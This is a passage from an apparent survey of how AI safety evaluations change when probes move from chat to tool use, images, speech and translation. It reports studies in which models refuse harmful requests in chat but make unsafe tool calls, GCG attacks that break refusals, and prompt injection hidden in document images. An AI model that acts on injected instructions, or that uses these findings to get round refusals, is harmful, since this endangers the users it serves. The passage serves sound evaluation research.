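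The models' refusal rankings in chat barely match their rankings in tool use. The rates in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.24 between the chat condition and the condition where models were told to act (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B refused almost equally often in chat, at 94.1% and 93.5%. When told to act, Llama refused 9.6% of requests and Gemma refused 78.0%, so no single correction to the chat scores could predict both results.

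By contrast, the rank correlation between the last two columns is about 0.86. Those two versions share their tools and system prompt, and the models seem to rank in much the same order on both.

However, most of the chat scores are close to 100%, so small random differences could determine how the models rank. A chat test that nearly every model passes would rank them poorly even if it measured the right property. The chat scores are more spread out in Rodríguez and colleagues' smaller experiment on privacy. They built 250 scenarios in which a user asks the model to send someone private information about a third party. The system prompt prohibited such disclosures and was the same in chat and with tools.

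Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% when told to use a tool. The model that refused least in chat, gpt-oss 20B, barely changed, from 34.0% to 29.6%. Across the eight models, those that refused more in chat tended to refuse less with tools (rank correlation about −0.67). With so few models, a correlation of this size could be due to chance, but the result makes it harder to attribute the weak match in the main experiment entirely to chat scores near 100%.

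Whether the chat version has low discrimination or measures a different property, a tester can't use its scores to identify which models will be safe as agents. An average drop of 40 points would be easier to deal with if every model's score fell by about that much.

When a model refuses both versions of a request, one refusal may be easier to overcome than the other. For each of seven models, Rodríguez and colleagues selected 8 to 12 requests that the model refused in both versions and attacked them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient for up to 40 steps. For the two Qwen and two Llama models, the attack overcame 83% to 100% of refusals with tools but 0% to 25% in chat. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack aimed for a compliant opening phrase in chat and a specific tool call with tools, and one may be easier to produce than the other.

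### Requests refused in chat but carried out with tools

Gupta and colleagues study individual requests, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in matched groups of three. Each group has a chat prompt, an ordinary tool-using prompt, and a tool-using prompt that adds pressure or a jailbreak-style story. Half of the groups, 384 per model, are harmful. Claude Opus 5 judged whether each chat response was a refusal. For the tool-using versions, a program checked for 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval.

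Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*:

D = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Qwen3 14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 requests in chat. With ordinary tool prompts, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so D is 150/289, or 52%. The next table gives the results for ordinary tool prompts, with the last column calculated from the other three.

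| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call after a chat refusal (D) | Unsafe call after no chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |

For every model, D is 1 to 7 points lower than the unsafe rate for all requests. The two rates would be equal if chat refusals were unrelated to safe tool use, so a refusal in chat has some predictive value. But the difference is small, which supports Gupta and colleagues' view that chat refusals are a poor guide to safe action.

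The comparison between models is less reliable. D only includes requests the model refused in chat, so each model is tested on a different selection of requests. Gupta and colleagues say this restriction makes D unaffected by how often a model refuses in chat, but a difference in refusals alone can change D. Suppose a set contains 50 blatant requests and 50 borderline ones, and two models behave identically with tools, making unsafe calls on 10% of the blatant requests and 50% of the borderline ones. If the first model refuses only the blatant requests in chat, its D is 10%. If the second refuses all 100, its D is 30%. The second model looks worse only because it refused more requests in chat. A fairer comparison would use only requests that every model refused.

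D also counts changes in only one direction, from a refusal in chat to an unsafe tool call. Mistral 7B changed this way on about 48 requests, but on about 129 others it didn't refuse in chat and made no unsafe call in the tool version. These aren't exact opposites, since a response that doesn't refuse may still be harmless. Reporting all four combinations of chat refusal or non-refusal with safe or unsafe tool use would show both kinds of change.

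The chat prompts also need a rerun to measure the noise floor, which is the share of refused requests that the model would not refuse a second time. If a model refuses a share r of requests on average and the runs are independent, the noise floor is at most 1 − r. It reaches that maximum when every request has the same chance of refusal. The maximum is 25% for Qwen3 14B, well below its D of 52%. For the other four models D is below the maximum, so we can't rule out noise from the published figures alone. The true noise floor is probably much smaller, judging by those Larsen measured at temperature 0. Still, a D of 10% is hard to interpret without knowing whether a rerun of the chat prompt would give 1% or 8%.

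A low D can also mean that a model rarely uses tools. Command R 7B has the lowest D partly because it uses tools less often in general. It used them on 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama 3.1 70B. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

Cartagena and Teixeira found a similar pattern. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, against 21% to 33% for the other five models. Among runs with at least one tool call, the rates for all six models were between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that much of Claude's advantage comes from avoiding tools. This second comparison may underrate Claude, because it excludes runs in which a model properly refused and so made no call. Comparing tool use on harmless requests better distinguishes caution about harmful requests from a general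 reluctance to use tools.

The figures for Llama 3.1 70B need particular care because they vary much more than the other models'. Its unsafe rate with ordinary tool prompts is 29% in Gupta and colleagues' main results, but 45% to 61% before any intervention in three later experiments in the same paper.

### Which comparisons survive changes in wording and scoring?

All these results are open to the objection that the wording and scoring change along with the tools. Gupta and colleagues name particular tools in their tool prompts but none in their chat prompts. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

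Two other experiments suggest that wording is not the main cause. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote each request in two ways, one naming the tools and one describing only the goal. The difference was statistically significant for only one of six models, GPT-5.2, and would not be significant after correcting for testing six models. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same harmful requests in chat and agent settings. Llama 3.1 8B refused 58% of them in chat and 3% as an agent. The wording of the requests cannot explain that gap, although the role description, the instructions and the tool list all changed together.

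The way developers write the tool list may also affect whether a model refuses. Pan and colleagues asked four models to judge whether each AgentHarm request was safe before acting on it. On average, the models refused 45% of requests when the tool descriptions were in the usual structured format for software, and 71% when they were in plain text with the same meaning. GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate instead fell from 66% to 57%. Measurements inside three open models, described in a later section, also suggest that the format has an effect.

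Scoring is a bigger problem for Rodríguez and colleagues. A language model judged refusals in the two conditions without tools, while a program checked for calls to the relevant tools in the other three. The scoring method therefore changed at the same point where refusals first fell sharply.

Comparisons that stay on one side of that point avoid this problem. The same judge scored the chat and agent-prompt conditions, so the finding that an agent prompt alone does little is fairly secure. The same program scored the two conditions that combined visible tools with an instruction to answer in prose, and between those two, the stronger system prompt lowered refusals in every model, by 2 to 16 points. The instruction to act then lowered them by another 3 to 44 points. That last drop may be partly artificial. If every response without a relevant tool call counts as a refusal, a model that followed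 the instruction to answer in prose and wrote something harmful would be counted as refusing.

This possible error would raise the apparent refusal rate when tools were visible, so it makes the first sharp fall more credible. Scoring errors could explain the fall only if the judge mistook many compliant chat responses for refusals. A second judge checked 40 chat responses per model and disagreed with the first on 5% to 33% of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two disagreed on 12.5%, far less than the 57-point fall between the agent-prompt condition and the condition that added tools. For Qwen3 8B, they disagreed on 27.5%, slightly more than the 25-point fall, so judge error could explain that fall.

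The program could also count a harmless first step, such as a web search, as compliance. To check this, Rodríguez and colleagues let the agents continue until they finished or refused. Seven models' refusal rates stayed within about 7 percentage points of the single-response figures. Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 7.5% to 31.6%, so the single-response test probably exaggerates how unsafe it is. It also met all of AgentHarm's criteria in only 6% of the runs where it called a harmful tool, compared with 12% to 59% for the others. Its willingness to start a task is therefore a poor measure of the harm it could do.

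AgentHarm's requests were written for agents, so the chat version is the adaptation. In chat, a model with no tools gets requests to send an email or book a hotel. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore don't count a response as a refusal if it only says that the model lacks the necessary tools. Even so, their breakdown implies that models refused 23% to 61% of the harmless counterparts in chat. Part of the near-perfect chat score on harmful requests may therefore come from the awkwardness of the task. The breakdown can't show how much this inflates the fall, because it covers only the conditions without tools. Running the harmless counterparts in all five conditions would show the size of this effect.

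Different agent set-ups can also give very different results for the same model. Qwen3 8B refused 35% of AgentHarm's public tasks, including those with hints, in Rodríguez and colleagues' single-response test, but 11% in Pan and colleagues' basic agent. Two teams' agent versions of the same chat probe may therefore be different tests, so testers need to report the system prompt, tool list and stopping rule along with the refusal rate.

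## Experiments that add images or speech

Testers can add images or speech to a probe in three ways. Take the earlier request for a message that would trick an elderly person into revealing a bank password. A tester could leave the typed request alone and attach an irrelevant picture. The tester could also put the same words into a picture or a recording. Or the tester could split the meaning between the text and the added media, for example by attaching a photograph of an elderly woman at her computer and typing a request for a message that would get "her" to share the password.

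An experiment moves the original request into a new form only if it puts the same words in a picture or recording. Attaching an irrelevant picture leaves the request in the text, so any change in the score is method bias. Splitting the request's meaning between the text and a picture or recording creates a new test item.

### Attaching a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent each prompt to a model twice, once alone and once with a blank white image. The image was the same for every prompt, so it contained no information about any particular request. The neutral prompts were ordinary instructions. The borderline prompts were harmless questions that look harmful, for example about privacy or self-harm. The harmful prompts came from the same benchmark as the borderline ones. The table gives percentages of 100 prompts, first without the blank image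 and then with it.

| Model | Neutral: refused | Borderline: refused | Harmful: unsafe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 2 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 → 2 | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 → 14 | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 → 2 | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

Refusals of borderline prompts rose by 23 to 51 percentage points on three of the four models. Refusals of neutral prompts rose by at most 2 points on every model except Flash-Lite. Unsafe responses to harmful prompts fell, but the fall was statistically significant only for Claude and Flash-Lite.

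Within one model, this looks like a general shift towards refusing. Borderline prompts are close to the point where the model starts to refuse, so a shift pushes many of them over it, while most neutral prompts are too far away to be affected. The size of the shift differs between models, so a tester can't apply the same correction to all of them. The four models refused 11% to 16% of borderline prompts without an image and 13% to 63% with one.

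Adding a blank image lowered Claude's rate of unsafe responses from 18%, the highest of any model tested, to 0%, the lowest. The differences between models without the image are small for 100 prompts, so their order is uncertain. If Claude's rate fell by the same amount when a tester moved these harmful requests into pictures, that alone wouldn't show that Claude recognises harm especially well in pictures, because the blank image contained nothing to recognise.

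The first 100 borderline prompts covered only two of the benchmark's ten topics, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues repeated the test with 30 prompts from each topic. The increases were slightly larger, at 52, 36 and 35 points. On Claude, 158 prompts changed from answered to refused and only one changed the other way, a difference too large to be due to chance.

### What explains the effect?

Blank images might be a special case, so the researchers also attached a line drawing of a rabbit. The drawing raised refusals by 48 points on Claude, 31 on GPT-4o-mini and 52 on Flash-Lite, while the blank image in the same experiment raised them by 54, 30 and 23. Any picture therefore seems to affect these models, but its content can change how much. Flash-Lite's refusal rate was also 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size.

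Telling these three models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the blank image had barely changed the refusal rate, the same instruction raised refusals to 47%. With no image attached, asking the model to respond to the text of the request raised refusals from 14% to 24%, and adding that any attached file was a placeholder raised them to 40%. An instruction to ignore an attachment can therefore cause refusals itself, so it is not a neutral control.

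Images also make the input longer. To test whether the added length caused the extra refusals, the researchers padded the typed prompts with irrelevant sentences and sent them to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The largest blank image added about 2,300 tokens and raised refusals from 54% to 86%, while the same amount of padding left refusals at 54%.

Companies that host models may add their own safety filters, which could react to attachments. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 3 12B through a commercial host and on their own servers, and refusals rose by 7 points either way. This is a weak control for the other models, because a host's filter could still account for part of a much larger increase. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B are more convincing, because it ran on the researchers' own servers with no filter. Its refusals rose by 28 to 32 points in three separate experiments,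 so the effect doesn't require a filter.

The blank image did not significantly change how often three other open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral 12B, refused borderline prompts. But it raised the rate of unsafe responses to harmful prompts from 48% to 81% on Pixtral and from 37% to 76% on an older model, LLaVA 1.5 7B. The same attachment can therefore shift measured safety in opposite directions on different models.

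Whether the blank image raises or lowers the attack success rate may also depend on how the request is written. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the image lowered the rate from 17% to 7% for plain requests and from 52% to 40% for requests disguised as set theory. For requests disguised as computer code, the rate rose from 63% to 73%, an increase that just missed statistical significance. So a tester can't measure an attachment's effect once and subtract it from every later result.

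### Putting the same words in a picture

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models, which accept both text and images, on 472 harmful requests. In some conditions, the typed text contained the harmful request and only the image varied. In others, the typed text neutrally asked for detailed steps to perform the activity in the image, and the harmful content appeared only in the image, either as words or as a picture. The table gives the percentage of requests refused.

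| Model | Typed request | Typed request, blank image | Harmful words in image | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.3 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.2 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
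| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 90.9 | 87.1 | 55.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

On average, the models refused 93% of typed requests, 88% when the harmful words were in the image and 65% when the image was a harmful picture. The models ranked in a similar order for typed requests and for words in images, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. For harmful pictures the correlation was about 0.56, but it would be 0.87 without one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking. Ten models, six of them from one developer, are too few to settle whether harmful pictures measure something different from typed requests.

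Li and colleagues conclude that refusals depend mainly on how much harmful text a model can extract from the image. The averages fit that conclusion, but a picture is also a vaguer request than text. A photograph of a man with a knife doesn't show what he plans to do, and a model that describes how to chop vegetables has complied without giving a harmful answer. The judge recorded only whether the model refused, so these figures don't measure how many of the other responses were dangerous. The section on measurements inside models covers whether typed and visual requests depend on the same parts of a model.

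The ten models refused harmless typed questions 1% to 6% of the time when the question appeared alone, and 11% to 60% of the time when an unrelated image of harmful words accompanied it. Some refusals of requests rendered as images may therefore be reactions to alarming words anywhere in the input.

### Checking that the model can read the image

A model that can't read or hear a request looks safe. Suppose a model gives unsafe responses to 20 of 100 typed requests. When the same requests are presented as images or speech, it misunderstands 40 and writes about something else, and it gives unsafe responses to 12 of the other 60. Its attack success rate falls from 20% to 12%, but the rate among the requests it understood is still 20%.

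In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model is processing for someone else. They distinguished whether a model could read the instructions from whether it acted on them. They gave six models the same documents as text and as page images. Some hidden instructions told the model to add a marker to its answer or to format the answer around one. The model should have ignored them and answered the user's question. This weakness differs from answering a harmful request, but the same checks apply.

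On Qwen3-VL-8B, these two kinds of instruction succeeded 71% of the time as text and 1% as images. When the researchers replaced each image with a typed transcript from optical character recognition (OCR), errors included, the success rate was 42%, so such reading errors could explain only part of the drop. Because OCR software may read better or worse than the model, they also asked models to copy out the hidden passage. GPT-5-nano correctly copied slightly more than half of the marker and formatting instructions from images but followed none of them.

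Copying tests can fail for reasons other than poor reading. Liu and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B to copy typed passages that told it to replace its answer with a fixed phrase. In 89 of 90 cases, the model followed that instruction instead of copying it. A model may also refuse to copy a harmful request that it has read correctly. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which compares written and pictured moral dilemmas, includes refusals among its transcription failures. Testers should count refusals separately, and can check legibility with harmless requests in the same font and size, which a model is less likely to refuse.

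Image settings also affect how often an attack succeeds. For the attack that replaced the answer, enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels raised success on Qwen3-VL-8B by more than 25 points, and so did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. Two teams that render the same probe with different image settings could therefore get very different results.

The number of wordings an attacker can try can also change the comparison. In a version with the instruction on a separate page, the gap between text and images for adding a marker on Qwen3-VL-8B was 37 points with one wording and 3 points with eight. On GPT-5-nano, a significant gap remained, so extra tries don't always remove the protection.

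### Speaking the same words

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave 1,400 harmful prompts to Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal, both as text and as synthetic speech. They used one neutral voice, so differences between speakers couldn't affect the results. A language model first judged whether each response showed understanding of the prompt, and the safety scores included only responses that passed.

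By their measure, safety performance deteriorated from text to speech by about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. These are relative changes, so the first figure doesn't mean that 31% of responses became unsafe. In their main results, Qwen2-Audio responded unsafely to only about 11% of the prompts it understood, and Phi-4 to about 10%.

Excluding misunderstood prompts is better than counting them as safe, but it creates a selection problem. If a model mishears mostly long, technical requests, the spoken test will contain fewer of them than the typed test. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that the model understood in both forms.

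The comprehension judge also had to accept refusals related to the request. But a bare "I can't help with that" is weak evidence of understanding, since a model could produce it after recognizing one alarming word. In samples of 50 responses, one researcher's labels matched the judge's 96% of the time on comprehension but only 68% on safety, so the safety scores are probably less reliable.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five languages with typed requests alone, the same typed requests with silence or background noise, and recordings of real people. The silence and noise were the audio equivalent of a blank image. Many of the requests came from M-ALERT, the translated test set described earlier, and the others concerned stereotypes. For most of the open models, adding silence or noise made unsafe or questionable responses more common, by up to 20 points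 for Mistral's Voxtral. The blank image had the opposite effect on three of the hosted models.

Recorded speech generally did worst, with 10% to 44% of responses unsafe or questionable, depending on the model. However, the recordings contained only the harmful statement, and a short typed question specified what the model should do with it. The comparison therefore changes the request's structure and some of its wording as well as the channel. Savoldi and colleagues did not test requests delivered entirely by speech, partly because models tend to understand them less well.

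They also had a separate category for responses that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest model overall, but 9.9% of its responses fell into this category. A judge that recorded only safe and unsafe responses would have counted them as safe.

Speech doesn't always weaken refusals. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared matched text and speech in English and Chinese. Models refused explicitly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but they often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech. The studies may disagree because they used different models and requests, and their results don't support a single correction for speech.

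A speaker's voice can affect whether a model refuses a request, even when the words are the same. *AOR-Bench* (2026) measures how often models refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of them in a male voice and 41.8% in a female voice. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often. If a tester records the original prompt in one voice and the rewrite in another, a difference in refusals may therefore be partly due to the voice.

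### When the harm depends on both parts

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger difference when the typed text was harmless by itself. In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the harm, compared with 53.3% when the harm became clear only from the image.

They read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. In 37%, the response ignored the dangerous part of the image. In the other 63%, the model responded to that part but didn't recognise the risk. For example, when a user asked for tips on swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", the model identified the item as a firearm and gave general advice anyway. A transcription check would not catch this failure, because the model identified the item correctly.

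Wang and colleagues tested a similar problem in speech, using harmless words that call for a different answer depending on the speaker or the surroundings, such as a child asking how to replace a ceiling light bulb. The leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded appropriately when told this in text. When the voice was the only clue, they often answered as they would an adult.

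Some models make the opposite mistake. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) records separately whether a model refuses a harmful request and whether it understands the harm. In its audio tests, Gemini often understood the harm but answered anyway, while Muse Spark often refused without understanding the harm. Muse Spark would do well on a test that counted only refusals, but we'd have little reason to expect it to refuse the right requests in another form.

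Experiments like these can reveal serious weaknesses, but testers shouldn't treat them as image or speech versions of a chat probe, because they also test whether the model can infer a harm that the chat probe states.

### Designing a fair comparison

Since an attachment can change the score by itself, the baseline for a request in an image should be the typed request with an irrelevant image. The total change then has two parts:

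rendered − typed = (typed with irrelevant image − typed) + (rendered − typed with irrelevant image)

In Li and colleagues' results, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate was 13.3 points lower when requests were rendered in an image than when they were typed. Adding a blank image to the typed requests raised its refusal rate by 10.0 points, so moving the words into the image lowered the rate by 23.3 points from that baseline. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate fell by 17.5 points from the typed requests but only 10.1 from the blank-image baseline. GLM therefore appears more affected by the rendering when the baseline is typed requests alone, but Qwen does when the baseline includes a blank image.

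A blank image may not be a close enough match for a page of text. In Zhang, Feng and colleagues' experiments, a picture of an irrelevant caption about a landscape raised Claude's refusals of borderline prompts by 60 points, while a blank image of the same size raised them by 32. Irrelevant text in the same size and style would be a better baseline. The rendered version also needs a typed line telling the model to answer the request in the image, so the baseline should include a similar line. For speech, the equivalent is a typed request with an irrelevant recording, ideally in the same voice.

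The tester should check the model's transcription in a separate session, so that the check doesn't influence its response to the request. The tester can then type out the model's transcript and send it with the irrelevant image to see how much of the change comes from misreading. The tester should also send harmless requests in the same forms, to check whether the model is just more cautious about the format.

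Finally, the same judge should score every version and receive the original typed request each time. If the judge has to read the image or listen to the recording, its mistakes may differ between versions. A transcript only partly solves this problem. Savoldi and colleagues gave their judge automatic transcripts of the recordings, so a transcription error could have changed the request the judge saw.

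## Statistical analyses of safety prompts across many models

Most of the experiments described so far tested no more than about ten models. That is enough to show that a rewrite changes the results, but rarely enough to tell whether a particular prompt became harder or the models became less safe. Separating the two requires responses from many models to many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt at this with attack prompts.

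The study used MultiJail, a set of 315 English attack prompts with translations into nine other languages, including Chinese, Korean, Swahili and Javanese. It ran every version ten times on 61 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and collected 1.9 million responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the responses. Two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed with its verdicts 93% and 97% of the time.

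### A formula that separates models, prompts and languages

Zhang and colleagues extended the two-parameter formula:

P(safe) = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

As before, θ is a model's safety level, b is a prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The other three terms are new:

- δ (delta) is how much safer this model is in this language than in English.
- γ (gamma) is how much harder the language makes every prompt.
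- τ (tau) is how much harder this prompt is in this language than b and γ predict.

All three are zero in English, so b is the prompt's difficulty in English. If the DIF term, τ, is positive, the translation draws more unsafe responses than we'd expect from models at that safety level.

The median absolute value of τ was 0.46 and the average discrimination was 2.72, which multiply to a shift of about 1.25 in the log odds. If nothing else changed, lowering the log odds of a safe response by that amount would take a model from 95% safe responses on the English prompt to 84% on the translation.

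The anchor problem applies here too, because either γ or τ could account for a shift common to a whole language. To address this, Zhang and colleagues held τ close to zero for the 40 anchor prompts and gave the other prompts a "horseshoe" prior, a starting assumption that most values of τ are near zero but a few may be very large. With this prior, the correlation between a language's γ and its average τ was 0.08, compared with 0.19 (ignoring the sign) under an ordinary bell-shaped prior.

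τ only identifies prompts that drifted more than the rest of the translation did, so a low τ doesn't show that a prompt kept its original strength.

### Models that were least safe in English

English produced the highest rate of unsafe responses in 22 of the 61 configurations, even though safety training is often weaker in other languages. The 22 are all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Claude. Most models appear at four randomness settings, so 20 of the 22 come from five base models. Counting each base model once gives 6 out of 16, a similar share from a much smaller sample.

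The difference is large for Grok, which responded unsafely to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Grok might have failed to understand Bengali, so Zhang and colleagues had another model look for signs of incomprehension. It found them in about 2% of Grok's responses in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and excluding those responses changed the unsafe rates by less than a percentage point. The DeepSeek result is less convincing because the model's unsafe rate was only about 3% across all ten languages, so small differences decided which language came last.

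Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with XSafety, a different set of prompts translated with Google Translate, and again found that 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English. A quirk of MultiJail's translations is therefore unlikely to be the cause. However, eight Grok configurations dropped out of the group and eight OpenAI configurations joined it, so the pattern depends on the prompts as well as the model family. Some of this turnover may be noise, because they ran each XSafety prompt only once.

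For a tester, this means that a lower attack success rate in translation isn't evidence that the translation softened the probe.

### The prompts that shifted most

Zhang and colleagues counted how many of the 275 non-anchor prompts were still harder than in English after allowing for each language's general effect. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. However, the threshold for counting a prompt depends on γ, which differs between languages. When the languages are ranked by the average size of τ, Javanese is still first, at 0.89, but Korean is second and Swahili is sixth of the nine, so the result for Javanese is more secure than the one for Swahili.

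Javanese, Bengali and Swahili also had more prompts that drew safe responses on some of the ten runs and unsafe ones on others. A tester who runs each version once will get the least reliable comparisons in these languages.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the largest shifts are concentrated in physical kinds of harm, with theft at the top. Theft's rank depends heavily on a single prompt about hot-wiring a car, which accounts for 7 of the 15 largest shifts, one in each of seven languages. Among the 100 largest shifts, the average τ for theft is 4.02. Without those seven entries it would be about 2.1, lower than for most other categories.

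The hot-wiring prompt was mistranslated into Bengali. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations, and Zhang and colleagues found six severe errors among the 50 translations with the highest τ.

| Subject of the English prompt | Language | Meaning of the translation | Safe responses | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot-wiring a car | Bengali | Warming up a car | 43% | 8.2 |
| Selling illegal drugs to children | Bengali | Selling them medicine | 70% | 5.2 |
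| Hot-wiring a car | Chinese | Less explicitly a theft | 88% | 2.4 |
| Drugging someone's drink | Chinese | Secretly drinking it | 91% | 1.8 |
| Drugging someone's drink | Bengali | Drinking it | 94% | 1.7 |
| Attacking a country with nuclear weapons | Bengali | Letting a country build them | 69% | 1.3 |

Every τ is positive, which means more unsafe verdicts than expected, even though most of these errors made the request milder. The models may have guessed the original meaning, or they may have answered the milder question and the judge marked harmless answers as unsafe. Someone would have to read the responses to find out. Either way, a tester who saw only the scores would conclude that safety training was failing in Bengali, when the translation needs fixing first.

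The exact size of the largest shifts is also uncertain. A τ of 8.2 implies that nearly every response to the English prompt was safe, so the responses give little information about exactly how easy the prompt is.

Translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, even though bad translations cause large shifts. The 1% is the square of a correlation of about −0.10 across all the prompts, and a few serious errors barely affect that correlation because most of the translations were adequate. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible. Six of these were in the top 50, where chance alone would put about two. The automatic quality scores were also weak measures, with average correlations of only 0.09 to 0.29 with the speakers' ratings.

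Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of three judge models and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the size of a shift and how much the judges disagreed. But for the 100 largest shifts, the judges disagreed on 17.7% of the responses checked, compared with 9.8% for the rest. Testers would act on these largest shifts, so they need human review even when the judge seems reliable on average.

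Some large shifts remained even where the translation was perfect. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual gap in 12. One Bengali prompt, for instance, was a request for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Five of the 12 prompts also came across differently, for example as less threatening or more formal. These differences are a plausible explanation for the 12 shifts, but the other 18 remain unexplained. Zhang and colleagues also report no similar check of well-translated prompts that hadn't shifted, so we can't tell whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

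### Prediction with and without the DIF term

If τ captures something real, including it should improve predictions of held-out responses. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that the formula gives a randomly chosen safe response a higher probability of being safe than a randomly chosen unsafe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They also tried predicting from a simple average, how often other configurations responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

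| Responses held back | With τ | Without τ | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| All from one model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |
| All in one language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |

The first row makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because the remaining data include the same models at other randomness settings. In the second row, which is a harder test, the DIF term improved the predictions for every family held back, so the shifts must be at least partly common to different developers' models. We would expect this if translation had changed the prompt itself. However, the simple average predicted better than the full formula in this test.

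When a whole language is missing, there are no data for estimating its τ, so the first two columns agree. The simple average fails completely for the same reason. A fairer comparison would have used each prompt's average in the other languages, which Zhang and colleagues did not include. Even so, 0.875 is encouraging, because it means that an analyst who knows how safe a model is and how hard a prompt is in other languages can predict a good deal about the responses to an untested translation. Most MultiJail prompts therefore seem to measure much the same thing in every language, but testers have to find the exceptions one by one. Language and type of harm together explain only 8.2% of the variation in τ, so a standard correction for Thai, or for prompts about fraud, would not be enough.

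The estimates are also repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split the data in half, the two sets of τ correlated at 0.90. This rules out random noise as the main cause, but a mistranslation produces estimates just as repeatable as those from a real weakness.

### How much depends on the anchors and the reference language?

Zhang and colleagues chose the anchors from the same responses they later analysed. As a check, they applied two older DIF methods, which match models by their total scores. With logistic regression, the median DIF statistic was 20.0 for the anchors and 51.8 for the other candidates, so the anchors do seem more stable.

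However, they are not fully stable. The same check flagged the average anchor for non-uniform DIF in three of the nine languages, and the average non-anchor in 5.6 of them. Some of these flags may come from counting near-copies of a model as separate test-takers. But the formula gives each prompt a single discrimination for all ten languages, so it cannot represent non-uniform DIF. When a translated prompt separates safer from less safe models less sharply than the original, the formula can only represent the change as a shift in difficulty or leave it unexplained.

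Because English is the reference, a prompt that is unusual only in English, perhaps because it contains slang, will appear to shift in every other language. That may have happened with "hot-wire", a term that translators could easily get wrong. More generally, the strongest pattern Zhang and colleagues found in τ was a shift common to all nine languages.

They refitted the formula nine times, using each of the other languages as the reference, and compared the lists of the 100 largest shifts. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of entries two lists share divided by the number of distinct entries across both, was 0.38. That means two lists shared about 55 of their 100 entries, compared with three or four expected by chance. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, since a reference language can't appear in its own list. The broader findings were more stable. The rankings of models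 had an average correlation of 0.88, and English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations.

So τ always describes a difference between two versions. English is the right reference for a tester who wants to replace an English probe with a Swahili one, but a poor reference for finding which of ten versions differs from the rest.

### Translated tests of mathematics and knowledge

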